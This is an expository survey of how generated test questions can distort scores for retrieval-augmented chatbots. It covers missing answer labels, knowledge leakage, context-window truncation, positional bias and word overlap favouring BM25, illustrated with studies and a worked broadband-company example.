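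There are two main ways to repair the labels. Cho and Lee record every chunk that states the same fact and accept any of them. Finding the duplicates cost $97 of the $660 they spent on 2,418 questions. Shen and colleagues search for all the pages that answer a question, and if there are more than five, they have a model add a distinguishing detail to it. Human annotators then corrected 8% of the labels.

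Some correct sources will still be missing. *MATRI* (2026), which describes an assistant for maternal health, labels several chunks per question as containing the answer. When the developers checked unlabelled chunks in the top ten results, 5.0% of those chunks contained the answer. The share of questions affected could be larger. If a question has eight unlabelled chunks in its top ten, an average of 0.4 of them will contain the answer but get no credit.

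A low score on repetitive documents can also reflect real difficulty, not just faulty labels. Even with all duplicates credited, the largest search model Cho and Lee tested found everything it needed for only 41.5% of the legal questions, compared with 88.7% on Wikipedia. Legal passages closely resemble one another but differ in meaning, so the right one is hard to pick out. Correcting the labels should leave this difficulty in the score, because users will face it too.

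### When the model already knows the answer

Both of these faults make a system look worse than it is. A third makes the search look better than it is, because the model answers from memory when the search has failed. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, call this knowledge leakage and measure it as the model's accuracy without any documents. They also measure how much accuracy rises when the model gets the right documents, which is the most that a perfect search could normally add.

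The effect on a search test follows from a simple equation:

score = h × r + (1 − h) × m

Here h is the share of questions for which the search finds the source, r is the accuracy when it does, and m is the accuracy when it doesn't. Suppose r is 90%, and search engine A finds 80% of the sources while B finds 60%. If the model knows nothing about the subject, the scores are 72% and 54%. If it can answer half of the questions without the source, they are 82% and 74%, and the gap shrinks from 18 points to 8. If it could answer 90% of the questions without the source, the two engines would both score 90%.

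A model's memory inflates the overall score only if the generated questions are easier to answer from memory than customers' own questions. When customers ask something the model can answer from memory, it will answer them correctly too. Either way, memory weakens the conclusion about search.

Leakage varies widely between collections. Cho and Lee asked GPT-5 Mini their generated questions with and without search, and averaged the with-search results over nine search models.

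| Collection | No documents | With search | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia | 73.7% | 80.8% | 7.1 |
| Annual reports | 42.3% | 55.9% | 13.5 |
| Federal law | 26.1% | 45.8% | 19.7 |
| Patents | 25.0% | 58.4% | 33.4 |

The model could have answered most of the Wikipedia questions without any search. But when the search missed something, the model gave the right answer to only 9.6% of the questions it had answered correctly without documents. It mostly relied on the incomplete results and declined to answer. Closed-book accuracy can therefore overstate m, especially for a chatbot that sticks closely to what it finds.

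Liu and colleagues built SeedRG, presented in May 2026, to produce questions that models can't answer from memory. The program takes an existing question with its supporting text and maps the chain of facts that leads to the answer. A language model then replaces the names in the question, text and answer with unfamiliar ones of the same kind. For example, a question about the lead singer of Hurlingham Reggae Band became one about the lead singer of Mellow Vibes Harmony. The program checks that the chain of facts still has the same structure, and asks a model the new question three times without documents. If any response is correct, the program tries other names.

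They applied this to three public question sets and tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without documents, the models correctly answered 31% to 82% of the original questions and 1% to 17% of the SeedRG versions. The paper's abstract reports a reduction of "at least 78%", but the reductions in its results range from 67% to 97%, with the smallest for Claude.

Simply asking a model for new questions worked less well. The prompt called for different names and facts, and for questions that nobody could answer without the accompanying text, but the models still answered 18% to 53% of the questions from memory. One question was about the nationality of the director of *Pan's Labyrinth*.

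The next table gives GPT-5's accuracy on the original questions from HotpotQA, a public question set based on Wikipedia, and on the two kinds of new question. The last two rows cover four search methods.

| What GPT-5 received | Original | Simply generated | SeedRG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No documents | 50.0% | 19.0% | 1.4% |
| The right documents | 83.8% | 69.0% | 43.2% |
| Results of the best search method | 86.5% | 67.0% | 47.3% |
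| Results of the worst search method | 83.8% | 24.0% | 29.7% |

Liu and colleagues argue that removing leakage exposes differences between search methods. On HotpotQA, the gap between the best and worst methods grew from about 3 points to 18, but the simply generated questions, which leak more, produced a gap of 43 points. On WikiHop, another of the three sets, the gap shrank for all three models, and GPT-5's fell from 19 points to 10. These gaps are rough estimates, since there were only 74 SeedRG questions for HotpotQA and 70 for WikiHop, but they suggest that leakage is only one of several things that determine how well a test separates search methods.

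SeedRG questions may also be harder for reasons unrelated to memory. On HotpotQA, GPT-5's accuracy with the right documents fell from 83.8% on the original questions to 43.2% on the SeedRG versions. Losing the help of memory would explain part of this drop, but probably not all of it. If we assume that GPT-5 still gets a question right with documents when it can answer it without them, then the documents let it answer about 68% of the original questions it didn't know, compared with 42% of the SeedRG questions it didn't know. GPT-5 showed no such drop on the other two sets, so the difficulty may come from how well the replacement names fit particular texts.

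SeedRG is better suited to comparing search methods than to testing one company's chatbot, because it rewrites the documents. A broadband company that replaced the names in its help pages would no longer be testing the pages its customers use. The company can still run its own questions once without documents and report that score beside the score with search. If the chatbot scores 82% with search and 15% without, most of its correct answers must depend on the documents. The company could also delete the questions the model answers from memory, but that changes the difficulty of the remaining set.

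### Testing what a model has learned from documents

Sometimes the developer wants to measure memory. After training a model further on a set of documents, the developer asks it closed-book questions about them. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) tests a training method this way, using articles and questions from the reading-comprehension benchmark QuALITY.

Knowledge the model had before training inflates its score. GPT-4 correctly answered 51.3% of the four-option QuALITY questions without seeing the articles, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. A score of 55% after training would therefore not show that a model had learned much. A developer needs the model's score from before training and should count only the gain.

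Invented documents largely avoid the problem. *FictionalQA* (2025) contains 7,500 questions, five for each of 1,500 fictional documents. The model that wrote the questions also tried to answer each one, once with the document and once without. If it succeeds without the document, the question can't show that another model learned the answer in training. *NanoKnow* (2026) uses small models whose entire training text is public, so the researchers can look up whether that text contained the answer to a question and compare the models' accuracy when it did and when it didn't.

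Closed-book tests can also underestimate what a model has learned. In *Autolearn* (2026), the score for a question was the share of the model's attempts that contained certain keywords. The score on a question about graphene rose from near zero to 54% after training, but the scores on nine others stayed at zero. The paper attributes the zeros to questions that required very specific words, which the model didn't produce even when it had learned the broader mechanism. That is plausible, but the scores can't confirm it, because a model that had learned nothing would also score zero.

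*FictionalQA* offers its questions in multiple-choice form so that a model doesn't have to produce the exact words of an answer. However, multiple-choice scores may stop rising while a model is still learning. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025) notes that one model's results on 16 multiple-choice tasks levelled off halfway through training. The paper proposes a test, built automatically from the important terms in a collection of documents, that measures how highly the model ranks the expected term among its predictions. On this test the model kept improving for much longer. A higher rank is a sign of learning, but the model may still not produce the term when a user asks for it.

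## How context windows limit what gets asked

A language model can write questions only about the text it receives. Its context window, the most text it can take in at once, limits that amount, and the developer's budget often limits it further. The system under test and the search model that finds its documents also have limits. The effect on the score depends on whether these limits exclude the same text.

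### Text beyond the cut

Suppose the broadband company has a contract handbook of 120,000 tokens, and its question-writing model has a context window of 32,000. If the program keeps only as much of the opening as fits, the model can't draw questions from the other 88,000 tokens, or 73% of the handbook. The actual loss is slightly larger, because the window also has to hold the instructions and the questions the model writes. With 4,000 tokens set aside for those, the model misses 77% of the handbook.

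The questions will look normal, so the developer may not notice that text is missing. The developer can check by recording where in the handbook each answer lies. If no answer lies in the last three quarters, the program has probably cut the text.

Many current models have windows of several hundred thousand tokens, so a handbook of this length often fits, but cost can then become the limit. *CRAwLeR* (2026), a paper about legal search, criticises a generator that puts the whole document into two prompts for each question. At that rate, 100 questions about the handbook would take 24 million input tokens. The paper also warns that a model's output can get worse at lengths far below its maximum window.

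### Questions that one chunk can answer

Most generators avoid truncating documents by splitting them into chunks and writing questions about each one. *YourBench* starts a new chunk when the next sentence differs enough in meaning from the last one, or when the chunk would otherwise be too long. The model can then write questions about every part of the document, but it never receives two distant parts together.

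Suppose customers can leave free of charge after the "minimum term", according to page 3 of the handbook, and page 40 sets that term at 12 months for some packages and 24 for others. A model given only page 3 may write a question about when a customer can leave for free, with "after the minimum term" as the answer key. A customer is more likely to ask "can i cancel in month 14", which can't be answered without both pages. A chatbot that usually finds one of the pages but rarely both will do better on the test than with customers.

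*YourBench* also combines randomly chosen chunks, so that some questions need information from more than one. But a handbook with 100 chunks has 4,950 possible pairs, and a random pair will rarely belong together. *DocSkill* (2026) instead uses a model to identify the topics and entities on each page, and writes questions from connected pages.

Chunking also affects which facts a question is about. In *Savaal*, Noorbakhsh, Chandler and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write quizzes about "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. When the prompt contained the whole paper, one question was about the main benefit of a common training algorithm, which a model could answer without the paper. When GPT-4o was given one section at a time, a question depended on details such as averaging the last 20 saved versions of the model. When it was given a summary, one question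 was inaccurate because the summary had left out a qualification. Questions like the first would tend to inflate scores on a search test, and questions like the other two would tend to deflate them, but single examples can't show how common each kind is.

One research team built a generator that lists a document's main ideas section by section, searches for three passages about each idea, and writes questions from those passages. For 21 doctoral dissertations and 50 conference papers, their authors rated its questions alongside ones that GPT-4o had written from the full text. Dissertation authors judged that 29.0% of the full-text questions did not test understanding, compared with 11.9% of the section-by-section questions. For the much shorter papers, the figures were 16.7% and 10.9%. The dissertations averaged about 26,500 words, or perhaps 35,000 tokens, well within GPT-4o's window of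 128,000 tokens. So question quality seems to suffer long before the text stops fitting, although the two methods differ in more than the amount of text in the prompt.

### Uneven coverage of documents that fit

Even when the whole document fits in the context window, a model may ask more about some parts than others. Chan and Chan (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection*, tested this for a login system that writes security questions from a user's personal documents, where an attacker has less to find out if most questions come from the opening. They asked ChatGPT-4 and Llama-3.3 for 20 questions about each of three documents and counted how many came from each quarter of the document, measured by word count. Both models drew more questions from the beginning and end than from the middle.

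Three documents are too few to establish much. Each model wrote 60 questions, so an even spread would put 15 in each quarter, and chance would often shift a quarter's count by three or four. A larger problem is that the documents may contain more to ask about at the beginning and end. A personal profile, for example, might open with a birthplace and schools and close with recent purchases. Agreement between the two models doesn't rule this out, because both read the same documents. It would be better to rearrange the sections and check whether the questions followed the position or the content.

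Questions can cluster at the start of a text even when the model cannot favour early sentences. In *Where is the answer?*, Saito, Sohn and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 one sentence at a time from the opening summaries of Wikipedia articles. The questions they kept were still concentrated on early sentences, probably in part because every summary has a first sentence but fewer have a sixth.

On short texts, models seem to spread their questions fairly evenly. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Ask Good Questions?*, had four models each write four questions about 256 Wikipedia passages averaging 140 words. GPT-4o then identified the sentences needed to answer each question. The questions drew on all parts of the passages, with slightly fewer from the two ends, whereas human annotators' questions in HotpotQA favoured the beginning. Both this study and Chan and Chan's used Llama-3.3,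 so the different results probably come from the texts or the task rather than the choice of model.

Studies of summaries make it more plausible that models favour the beginning and end of long texts. *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (Wan, Vig and colleagues, 2024) found that models often summarised the beginning and end of long inputs more accurately than the middle. *ARC* (2025) found that models' summaries of long legal cases also covered the middle less than the beginning and end. The reference summaries of those cases did not show this pattern, so the layout of the documents is unlikely to explain it. The document summaries that *YourBench* supplies with each chunk may therefore leave out the middle too.

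Models probably ask less about the middle of long documents, but these studies can't show how much less. Most of the models tested are more than a year old. Comparable measurements seem to be lacking for the long-window models of late 2026, which may do better.

Developers can spread questions across a document themselves rather than leave it to the model. Chan and Chan split each document and ask for the same number of questions from every segment. *HMARS* (2026) gives GPT-5.1 whole documents of 20,000 to 120,000 tokens and tells it to find three to five facts in different sections before it writes a question. The pipeline keeps a question only if answering it requires at least four chunks of 1,024 tokens. After this and other checks, 29 documents yielded 195 questions. Such a test covers links between distant parts of a document but has none of the simple questions many users ask.

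### Reading or searching

The context window of the system being tested helps determine whether a score measures only reading or also search. A model with a 128,000-token window could read all of a 60,000-token manual, while one with a 32,000-token window would have to search it. Their scores on the same questions would not be a clean comparison of the two models.

Some tests shorten the document instead. *MÖVE* (2026), a test for German public-sector work, reserves space for the answer, then cuts text from the end of the document until the rest fits the model's window. It avoids chunking in order to measure the models rather than the software around them. Cutting text penalises models with short windows, as the paper acknowledges, because they may not receive the text that an answer depends on. That penalty is fair if users will have the same setup, but too harsh if the finished product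 will search the document.

*Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) tries to separate the effect of length from the loss of evidence. Many experiments shorten a prompt by removing its middle, which can delete the answer. The alternative is to identify the text needed for the correct answer and delete only other text. A developer could use this to shorten documents to fit every model's window, but the shortened documents would be easier to read than the real ones because they would contain less irrelevant material.

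Shortening documents can also improve a system's accuracy. *UniCoRn* (2026) tested an AI agent that repeatedly searches 100,000 documents and receives up to five at a time. The agent answered 40.8% of questions correctly when it received only the first 512 tokens of each document, and 26.4% when it received full documents. When a second model re-sorted the search results first, the figures were 45.9% and 18.6%. With full documents, the average number of searches fell from 9.6 to 4.7 without re-sorting and from 9.5 to 3.1 with it, probably because the documents filled the agent's context window and left less room for further searches.

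### Search models that see only the opening

Dense search uses an embedding model, which turns each document or chunk into one or more lists of numbers that represent its meaning. Embedding models also have context windows, often shorter than the chatbot's. *ItColBERT* (2026), a paper about an Italian search model, reports a test collection in which the median document had 2,666 tokens. The search model indexed only the first 512 tokens of each document, and every document was longer than that, so the index covered 20.2% of the collection's text.

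The original comparison was unfair because the keyword method BM25 had indexed the full documents, while the search model had missed some of the text. Further training would not have exposed the model to that text. The developers then split the documents into overlapping chunks of 2,000 characters and gave each document the score of its highest-scoring chunk. After this change, the two methods were statistically tied.

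A model may also neglect text that fits in its window. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) placed the same evidence sentence at the beginning or end of a document and found that search models ranked the document higher when the evidence came at the beginning.

In *Position-Aware Heterogeneous Information Retrieval Benchmark*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built PosIR to measure this preference separately from document length. They told a model to write questions about a randomly chosen part of each document and then to locate the passage with the answer. To check the passage, they deleted it from the document and kept the question only if other models then rated the document as less relevant. The answers were spread broadly across the documents, so telling a model where to look seems to work, at least for texts of up to about 2,000 tokens.

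They tested ten embedding models in ten languages. Their measure of search quality, nDCG@10, gives a question full credit if its source comes first, half if it comes third, and none if it is outside the top ten. They also calculated a position sensitivity index for each model by dividing documents into 20 equal parts and comparing the search scores for answers in each part:

sensitivity = 1 − (score for the worst part ÷ score for the best part)

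A value of 0 means the answer's position makes no difference. The table gives nDCG@10 on a scale of 0 to 100 for three of the models and the average sensitivity of all ten.

| Document length (tokens) | KaLM-Embedding-12B | NV-Embed-v2 | inf-retriever-v1 | Average sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 512 | 74.0 | 70.5 | 74.7 | 0.18 |
| 512 to 1,024 | 54.6 | 47.1 | 65.0 | 0.32 |
| 1,024 to 1,536 | 35.1 | 26.3 | 59.8 | 0.39 |
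| 1,536 to 2,048 | 27.7 | 16.3 | 54.7 | 0.41 |

The three models score nearly the same on short documents but very differently on long ones. KaLM-Embedding-12B had the highest score of the ten models on MMTEB, a widely used benchmark, but came second to last on PosIR's longest documents. Zeng and colleagues attribute the declines of KaLM-Embedding-12B and NV-Embed-v2 to training on mostly short texts. NV-Embed-v2 was also trained mainly on English, which probably lowers its average across ten languages.

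Most of the models did better when the answer was near the beginning. NV-Embed-v2 did better when it was near the end, and its sensitivity on the longest documents was 0.81, meaning its score for the worst part was 19% of its score for the best. Such a strong bias is avoidable, since the sensitivity of inf-retriever-v1 never exceeded 0.21 in this test.

Chunk length therefore affects the search as well as the questions. The 1,000-word chunks that van Elburg and colleagues used come to roughly 1,300 tokens in English, and the average sensitivity at that length was 0.39. The assistant for the ATLAS experiment searches pieces of about 256 tokens, and position should matter much less at that length.

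### Position effects in learned knowledge

Closed-book tests can have a similar problem. Saito and colleagues trained Llama-2 models on Wikipedia texts about films from 2023, then asked questions without supplying the texts. The smallest model gave exactly the right answer to 40.9% of questions about a text's first sentence, but only 6% to 12% of questions about later sentences. The largest model scored 65.3% on first sentences and 22% to 28% on later ones.

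Later sentences may contain harder facts, so the researchers also moved the same sentence to different positions before training. Accuracy still fell when the sentence came later. The researchers suggest that the model learns to produce each sentence from the ones before it, which a question doesn't supply. Replacing some of the training text with random tokens reduced the problem, raising the largest model's accuracy on second sentences from 27.2% to 48.8%.

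These models are from 2023, and newer models and training methods may behave differently. Still, the results show how much the mix of questions can matter. The smallest model scored 14.9% with equal weight for each position, but it would score about 25% if half the questions were about first sentences and the rest were spread evenly over the later positions.

### When the limits inflate or deflate the score

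Uneven coverage biases the score the same way uneven topic shares do. The score is too high when the parts a system handles well make up a larger share of the test's questions than of users' questions, and too low when they make up a smaller share.

The inflation can be severe when the question-writing model and the system see the same shortened text, for example because the developer loads documents with the same code for both. Suppose both receive only the first 32,000 tokens of the 120,000-token handbook, and the system correctly answers 90% of questions about that part and none about the rest. It scores 90% on the generated test, but 24% with users who ask about all parts equally.

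Now suppose only the system's copy is cut, while the generated questions cover the whole handbook evenly. The system scores 24% on those questions. If 80% of users' questions are about the opening, the system scores 72% on users' questions, and the test deflates the result by 48 points. But if users ask evenly about the whole handbook, 24% is correct, even though most of the questions concern text the system never saw.

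Users may well ask more about the openings of texts, since writers often put the most important information first. Zeng and colleagues note that in MS MARCO, which uses real web searches, most answers are near the start of the text. Some of that skew could come from how the search engine and annotators selected the texts, so it is weak evidence about what users want.

A developer can look for these problems by scoring questions separately according to where the answer appears in the document. A sharp drop after 512 or 32,000 tokens suggests that some part of the system is cutting documents there, and splitting them into shorter chunks will probably help more than a better language model. The check works only if the test has questions about text beyond the cut, so the developer should generate questions from every part of the document.

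## How seeing the answer changes the wording of a question

The text in the prompt limits which facts a question-writing model can ask about and also supplies wording for the questions. The broadband passage contains the sentence "Reconnection costs £25, and we waive the fee if you renew for 12 months." A model given this sentence might write "How much is the reconnection fee?" A customer with the same need might type "do i have to pay if i move", because they don't know what the company calls the charge, or even that the charge exists.

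People who have read the answer do the same. Clark, Choi and colleagues (2020), in *TyDi QA*, a question set in 11 languages, attribute this to priming, which makes people more likely to use a word they have just read. They therefore collected questions from people who had seen only the first 100 characters of a Wikipedia article and wanted to know something those characters didn't tell them. Such questions tend to be vaguer as well as differently worded. "What is sugar made from?" could be about plants or about a chemical formula, and someone who had just read about sugar cane would probably have specified which. The extra detail is probably one reason the generated questions in the Warsaw study were more than twice as long as the students'.

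### Why shared words help a search

BM25, the standard keyword method, adds up a score for every word that a question shares with a chunk. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) uses a common version, in which each shared word contributes its weight multiplied by a frequency factor. The weight depends on how rare the word is:

weight = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

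N is the number of chunks in the collection, and n is the number that contain the word. The frequency factor rises if the word occurs several times in the chunk and falls if the chunk is long. The factor is 1 for a word that occurs once in a chunk of average length.

Suppose the broadband company has 1,000 chunks, with these invented counts. The table leaves out words such as "the" and "if", which are too common to affect the score much.

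| Word | Chunks containing it | Weight | In the passage? | Who used it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| reconnection | 4 | 5.4 | Yes | Model |
| fee | 120 | 2.1 | Yes | Model |
| pay | 150 | 1.9 | No | Customer |
| move | 200 | 1.6 | Yes | Customer |

The passage scores 7.5 for the model's question and 1.6 for the customer's. Only three other chunks contain "reconnection", so the passage will almost certainly rank in the top four for the model's question. For the customer's question, most of the 150 chunks that contain "pay" will outrank it. A chatbot that relies on BM25 would answer the model's question and probably fail on the customer's, although the same sentence answers both.

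Dense search compares embeddings rather than words, so "pay" can match "costs" or "fee". *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings* when the passage has "villain". Shared words still help dense search indirectly, because texts that use the same words usually get similar embeddings.

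In *FormBench*, Venugopal, Olivetti and Welch (2026) measured how much each retrieval method depends on the words a question shares with its source. They had Claude generate questions from patents on chemical formulations, then had GPT-4o reword 1,500 of them. One ordinary rewrite lowered nDCG@10 by 22% for BM25 and by 7% to 10% for six embedding models. Rewriting the questions further, until they shared far fewer words with their sources, brought the losses to 77% for BM25 and 43% to 52% for the six models. A seventh embedding model scored close to zero throughout.

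The wording also changed which method scored higher. On the original questions, BM25 scored 0.38 and the embedding model Qwen3-Embed scored 0.24. After the heaviest rewording, BM25 scored 0.09 and Qwen3-Embed scored 0.12. Venugopal and colleagues had not yet checked whether the reworded questions kept their meaning, so some of the drop may come from lost information rather than the change in wording. But lost information would affect every method, so it wouldn't easily explain why BM25 dropped so much more than the others.

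### Questions from readers and questions from searchers

The problem is older than model-written questions. For *SQuAD* (2016), crowdworkers read a Wikipedia paragraph and wrote up to five questions about it. The instructions asked them to use their own words, and the website disabled copying and pasting from the paragraph. *Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019) started instead from queries people had typed into Google. An annotator then looked for an answer on a Wikipedia page from the top five search results.

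SQuAD's precautions didn't stop its writers from borrowing words. Clark and colleagues counted the words that an English question shared with the 200 characters around its answer, ignoring the 100 most frequent words. The average was 1.52 shared words for XQuAD, whose English questions come from SQuAD, and 0.38 for their own set, whose writers had not seen the answers. Question length may explain part of the difference, since longer questions have more chances to share a word.

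Karpukhin and colleagues compared BM25 with dense search on five question sets. The table gives the percentage of questions for which at least one of the top 20 passages contained the answer. The second column follows *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (Lee, Chang and Toutanova, 2019), which sorted the same five sets by what the question writers knew.

| Question set | What the writer knew | BM25 | Dense | Lead of dense search |
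| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | Neither answer nor passage | 59.1 | 78.4 | +19.3 |
| WebQuestions | Neither answer nor passage | 55.0 | 73.2 | +18.2 |
| CuratedTrec | Neither answer nor passage | 70.9 | 79.8 | +8.9 |
| TriviaQA | The answer | 66.9 | 79.4 | +12.5 |
| SQuAD | The answer and the passage | 68.8 | 63.2 | −5.6 |

BM25 did better than the other method only on SQuAD, the one dataset whose question writers had the passage in front of them. A developer who tested the two methods on SQuAD would have picked BM25, which did worse on people's own searches. Knowing the answer without seeing the passage, as TriviaQA's quiz writers did, seems to matter much less.

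Besides borrowed words, SQuAD's narrow range of articles helps explain BM25's advantage. Karpukhin and colleagues point out that the questions come from only about 500 articles, which gave their dense model a narrow set of examples to learn from. Results from Lee and colleagues suggest that this matters a lot. They trained a different dense model and measured how often the whole system gave exactly the right answer. BM25 led by 13 points on SQuAD questions about new articles, but by only 1.6 on questions held back from the training data, which were largely about the same articles. On Natural Questions, the dense model beat BM25 by 6.8 points. Since it didn't beat BM25 on SQuAD even after training on the same articles, wording probably explains part of BM25's advantage there, but less than the 13-point lead would suggest. The exact gaps are out of date because embedding models have improved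 since 2020.

### How annotators find the passages matters too

Even real questions can give an unfair test of search, because someone has to find the passages that answer them. In *PolQA*, Rybak, Przybyła and Ogrodniczuk (2022) found passages for the same 7,000 Polish quiz questions in three ways and measured lexical overlap, the share of a question's words that also occurred in the matching passage, counting different forms of a word as the same.

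| How they found candidate passages | Lexical overlap |
| --- | --- |
| Annotators searched freely | 35.6% |
| A dense search model proposed passages | 42.8% |
| BM25 proposed passages and another model re-ranked them | 51.5% |

Annotators checked the passages in all three cases. The questions were the same, so their wording can't explain the differences. But the three methods found passages for different numbers of questions (6,296, 4,456 and 5,402), so the second and third may have missed the questions that overlap least with their passages. That would be part of the same bias, since a question drops out of the test if the search can't find its passage.

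If a developer uses BM25 to find the sources for customers' questions, BM25 will score too high on those questions. Comparing that score with the one from the generated test will then understate how much the generated test inflates BM25's score. Rybak and colleagues avoided this by testing their systems only on passages that annotators had found freely.

### A controlled test of vocabulary

SQuAD and Natural Questions differ in many ways besides wording. Fensore, Dhole and colleagues (2026) varied the wording deliberately in *How Fine-Grained Should a RAG Benchmark Be?* Their framework, HieraRAG, uses the DataMorgana generator to write questions about randomly chosen web pages. For one experiment, they generated 1,000 questions in four roughly equal groups, with vocabulary similar to or distant from the page's and content that was simple or complex. BM25 searched a collection of about 15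 million web documents, and a small language model, Falcon-3-10B, wrote answers from the top ten chunks.

The search was scored by mean average precision (MAP). At each relevant document in a question's list of results, one notes what share of the results so far are relevant. The average of these shares is the question's average precision, and MAP is the mean over all questions. If only one source counts as relevant for each question, MAP is the same as mean reciprocal rank.

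The answer score was the similarity between the embeddings of the system's answer and the answer key, with a maximum of 1.

| Vocabulary | Content | Questions | MAP | Answer similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similar | Simple | 252 | 0.547 | 0.637 |
| Similar | Complex | 265 | 0.566 | 0.672 |
| Distant | Simple | 265 | 0.237 | 0.578 |
| Distant | Complex | 218 | 0.164 | 0.578 |

Overall, MAP fell 64%, from 0.557 with similar vocabulary to 0.201 with distant vocabulary. Complexity made much less difference. Answer similarity fell only about 12%, from 0.655 to 0.578.

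The answer scores fell less than the search scores, for several possible reasons. In a collection of 15 million documents, other pages may well have contained the answer. Falcon could also have learned some answers in training. And a wrong answer on the right subject can still score high on answer similarity, because its embedding can be close to that of the correct answer. The experiment can't separate these causes, so the 12% shouldn't be read as the fall in correct answers.

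Suppose a company tested this system only on questions with similar vocabulary, while 80% of its customers' questions used distant vocabulary. MAP, which measures the search, would be 0.557 on the test and about 0.27 with customers, so the test score would be about twice the real one. Answer similarity would be inflated much less, at 0.655 on the test and 0.59 with customers.

These figures come from a single keyword-search system. Fensore and colleagues say that BM25's reliance on exact words probably enlarged the effect, and the FormBench results suggest the same. The distant wording came from a model following instructions rather than from users. Some of those questions may also have been vaguer, which would make the source harder to find with any search method.

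BM25 can also have a real advantage over dense search. In *BM25 Wins at Scale*, which uses questions about a company's internal documents, BM25 still led by 10 to 12 points after the researchers reworded about 150 of the questions. Such questions often contain exact terms, and the collection includes documents that are similar in meaning to the right one but contain the wrong facts. If employees would type the same terms, a system that matches them should score higher.

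### Words that users could not have known

A shared word inflates a score only if real users would be less likely to type it. Ma, Wanyan and colleagues (2026) tried to identify such words in *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation*. They used 100 search tasks, each with a short backstory, such as one about a friend worried about mad cow disease after a trip to Britain. 263 crowdworkers had already written 10,835 queries from the backstories, without seeing any search results. Ma and colleagues had eight language models write 77,004 queries for the same tasks under five prompt conditions.

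They split every query into concepts, which are words or short phrases, and put each concept in the first of these zones that it fitted:

- Backstory: the concept appears in the backstory.
- Common among people: at least 10% of the workers on that task used it.
- Rare among people: at least one worker used it, but fewer than 10% did.
- Generic: it is too ordinary to identify a subject.
- Answer side: it is among the 200 most distinctive terms in the relevant documents and occurs in at least two of them. By this point, the earlier zones have ruled out concepts from the backstory or from any worker's query.
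- Unassigned: everything else.

The intrusion rate of a query is then:

intrusion rate = answer-side concepts ÷ all concepts that are not generic

A person might search for "mad cow disease symptoms in humans", but one model's query included "prion disease" and "Creutzfeldt-Jakob", which appear in neither the backstory nor any worker's query. A query's intrusion rate is the share of its non-generic concepts that are on the answer side, so a query with two such concepts out of eight has a rate of 25%.

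Across all the models' queries, 7.4% of non-generic concepts were on the answer side. The table gives this share for each prompt, along with two scores for BM25 search.

| Who wrote the queries | Intrusion rate | nDCG@10 | bpref |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 0% by definition | 0.203 | 0.169 |
| Models given only the backstory | 6.8% | 0.161 | 0.213 |
| Models told to write as experts | 5.6% | 0.140 | 0.214 |
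| Models told to avoid unsupported terms | 6.3% | 0.180 | 0.192 |
| Models also shown excerpts from relevant documents | 8.0% | 0.178 | 0.238 |
| Models also shown key terms from relevant documents | 10.2% | 0.182 | 0.244 |

Showing the models excerpts raised the rate only from 6.8% to 8.0%, so most of the answer-side terms seem to have come from what the models already knew. Hiding the source would therefore remove only part of the problem. But these models were writing queries for a person in a described situation. A model asked to write a question about a particular passage may borrow more from it, so 7.4% is not an estimate for tests that developers generate from documents.

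It isn't clear whether the models' queries were easier than people's. They scored worse by nDCG@10 but better by bpref. nDCG@10 counts documents that nobody has judged for relevance as irrelevant, while bpref ignores them. Existing judgements covered 91% of the top ten results for people's queries but only 59% for queries from models given just the backstory, so the nDCG@10 scores for the models' queries are probably too low. But when a neural model re-ranked BM25's results, the models' queries scored worse by bpref too.

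Other findings also weaken the case that answer-side concepts distort evaluations:

- Many of the flagged concepts were false alarms. Three annotators checked 220 of them and decided that 45.5% would have required research. Adding those that a person might know from experience gives 68.2%, which Ma and colleagues call relaxed precision. If that share held for all flagged concepts, the overall rate would be about 5% rather than 7.4%.
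- The rate depends on what counts as a distinctive term. In one check, using the top ten terms instead of the top 200 reduced it from 6.2% to 1.9%.
- After Ma and colleagues accounted for the prompt and the length of the query, the intrusion rate explained less than 2% of the variation in overall search scores.

These concepts can matter a good deal for individual queries. When Ma and colleagues deleted them from 14,755 queries, nDCG@10 fell by an average of 0.066, more than it fell when they deleted the same number of other words. The effect largely disappears in the overall scores because only about a third of the queries written without documents contained such a concept. Adding one to a query that had none also lowered the score slightly, so the effects partly cancel out. The large differences between people's and models' queries must come mostly from other factors, such as their other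 word choices.

### Better instructions or better selection

Ma and colleagues compared two ways of keeping answer-side concepts out of queries. Telling the models to avoid terms that the backstory didn't support, and giving an example, cut the share of queries with at least one answer-side concept from 33.5% to 20.7%. Asking for expert queries instead raised that share to 41.5%. The intrusion rate fell in that case only because longer queries diluted it.

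The other approach was to generate between 455 and 770 candidate queries for each task and have a program choose the one with the fewest answer-side concepts. For 99 of the 100 tasks, the chosen query had none. Five candidates per task were enough to find such a query for 95% of tasks. Some of this success is automatic, because the same rules selected the queries and counted the remaining concepts. If the rules missed a word that no user would know, the chosen query could still contain it.

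Selection worked better in the experiment, but most developers couldn't copy it because its rules require dozens of human queries for each task and a set of documents that people have already judged. A company that had all this would have much less need for generated questions. A language model can't easily replace the people, either. When six models classified concepts that human annotators had said would require research, they labeled 16% to 32% of them common knowledge. CoverSynth's check, in which a model plays a typical user, may have the same weakness.

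Giving the model more specific instructions takes less work. For 40 tasks, Ma and colleagues gave the models a list of concepts to avoid, and 94.9% of the 930 new queries contained no answer-side concepts. The broadband company could forbid "reconnection" and "waive" in questions about the moving-house passage. *OBLIQ-IR* (2026), which generates questions to train a search model, instructs the generator to avoid names and rare words from the source. On three of its four tasks, these questions overlapped with their sources about as much as a set of deliberately indirect test questions did.

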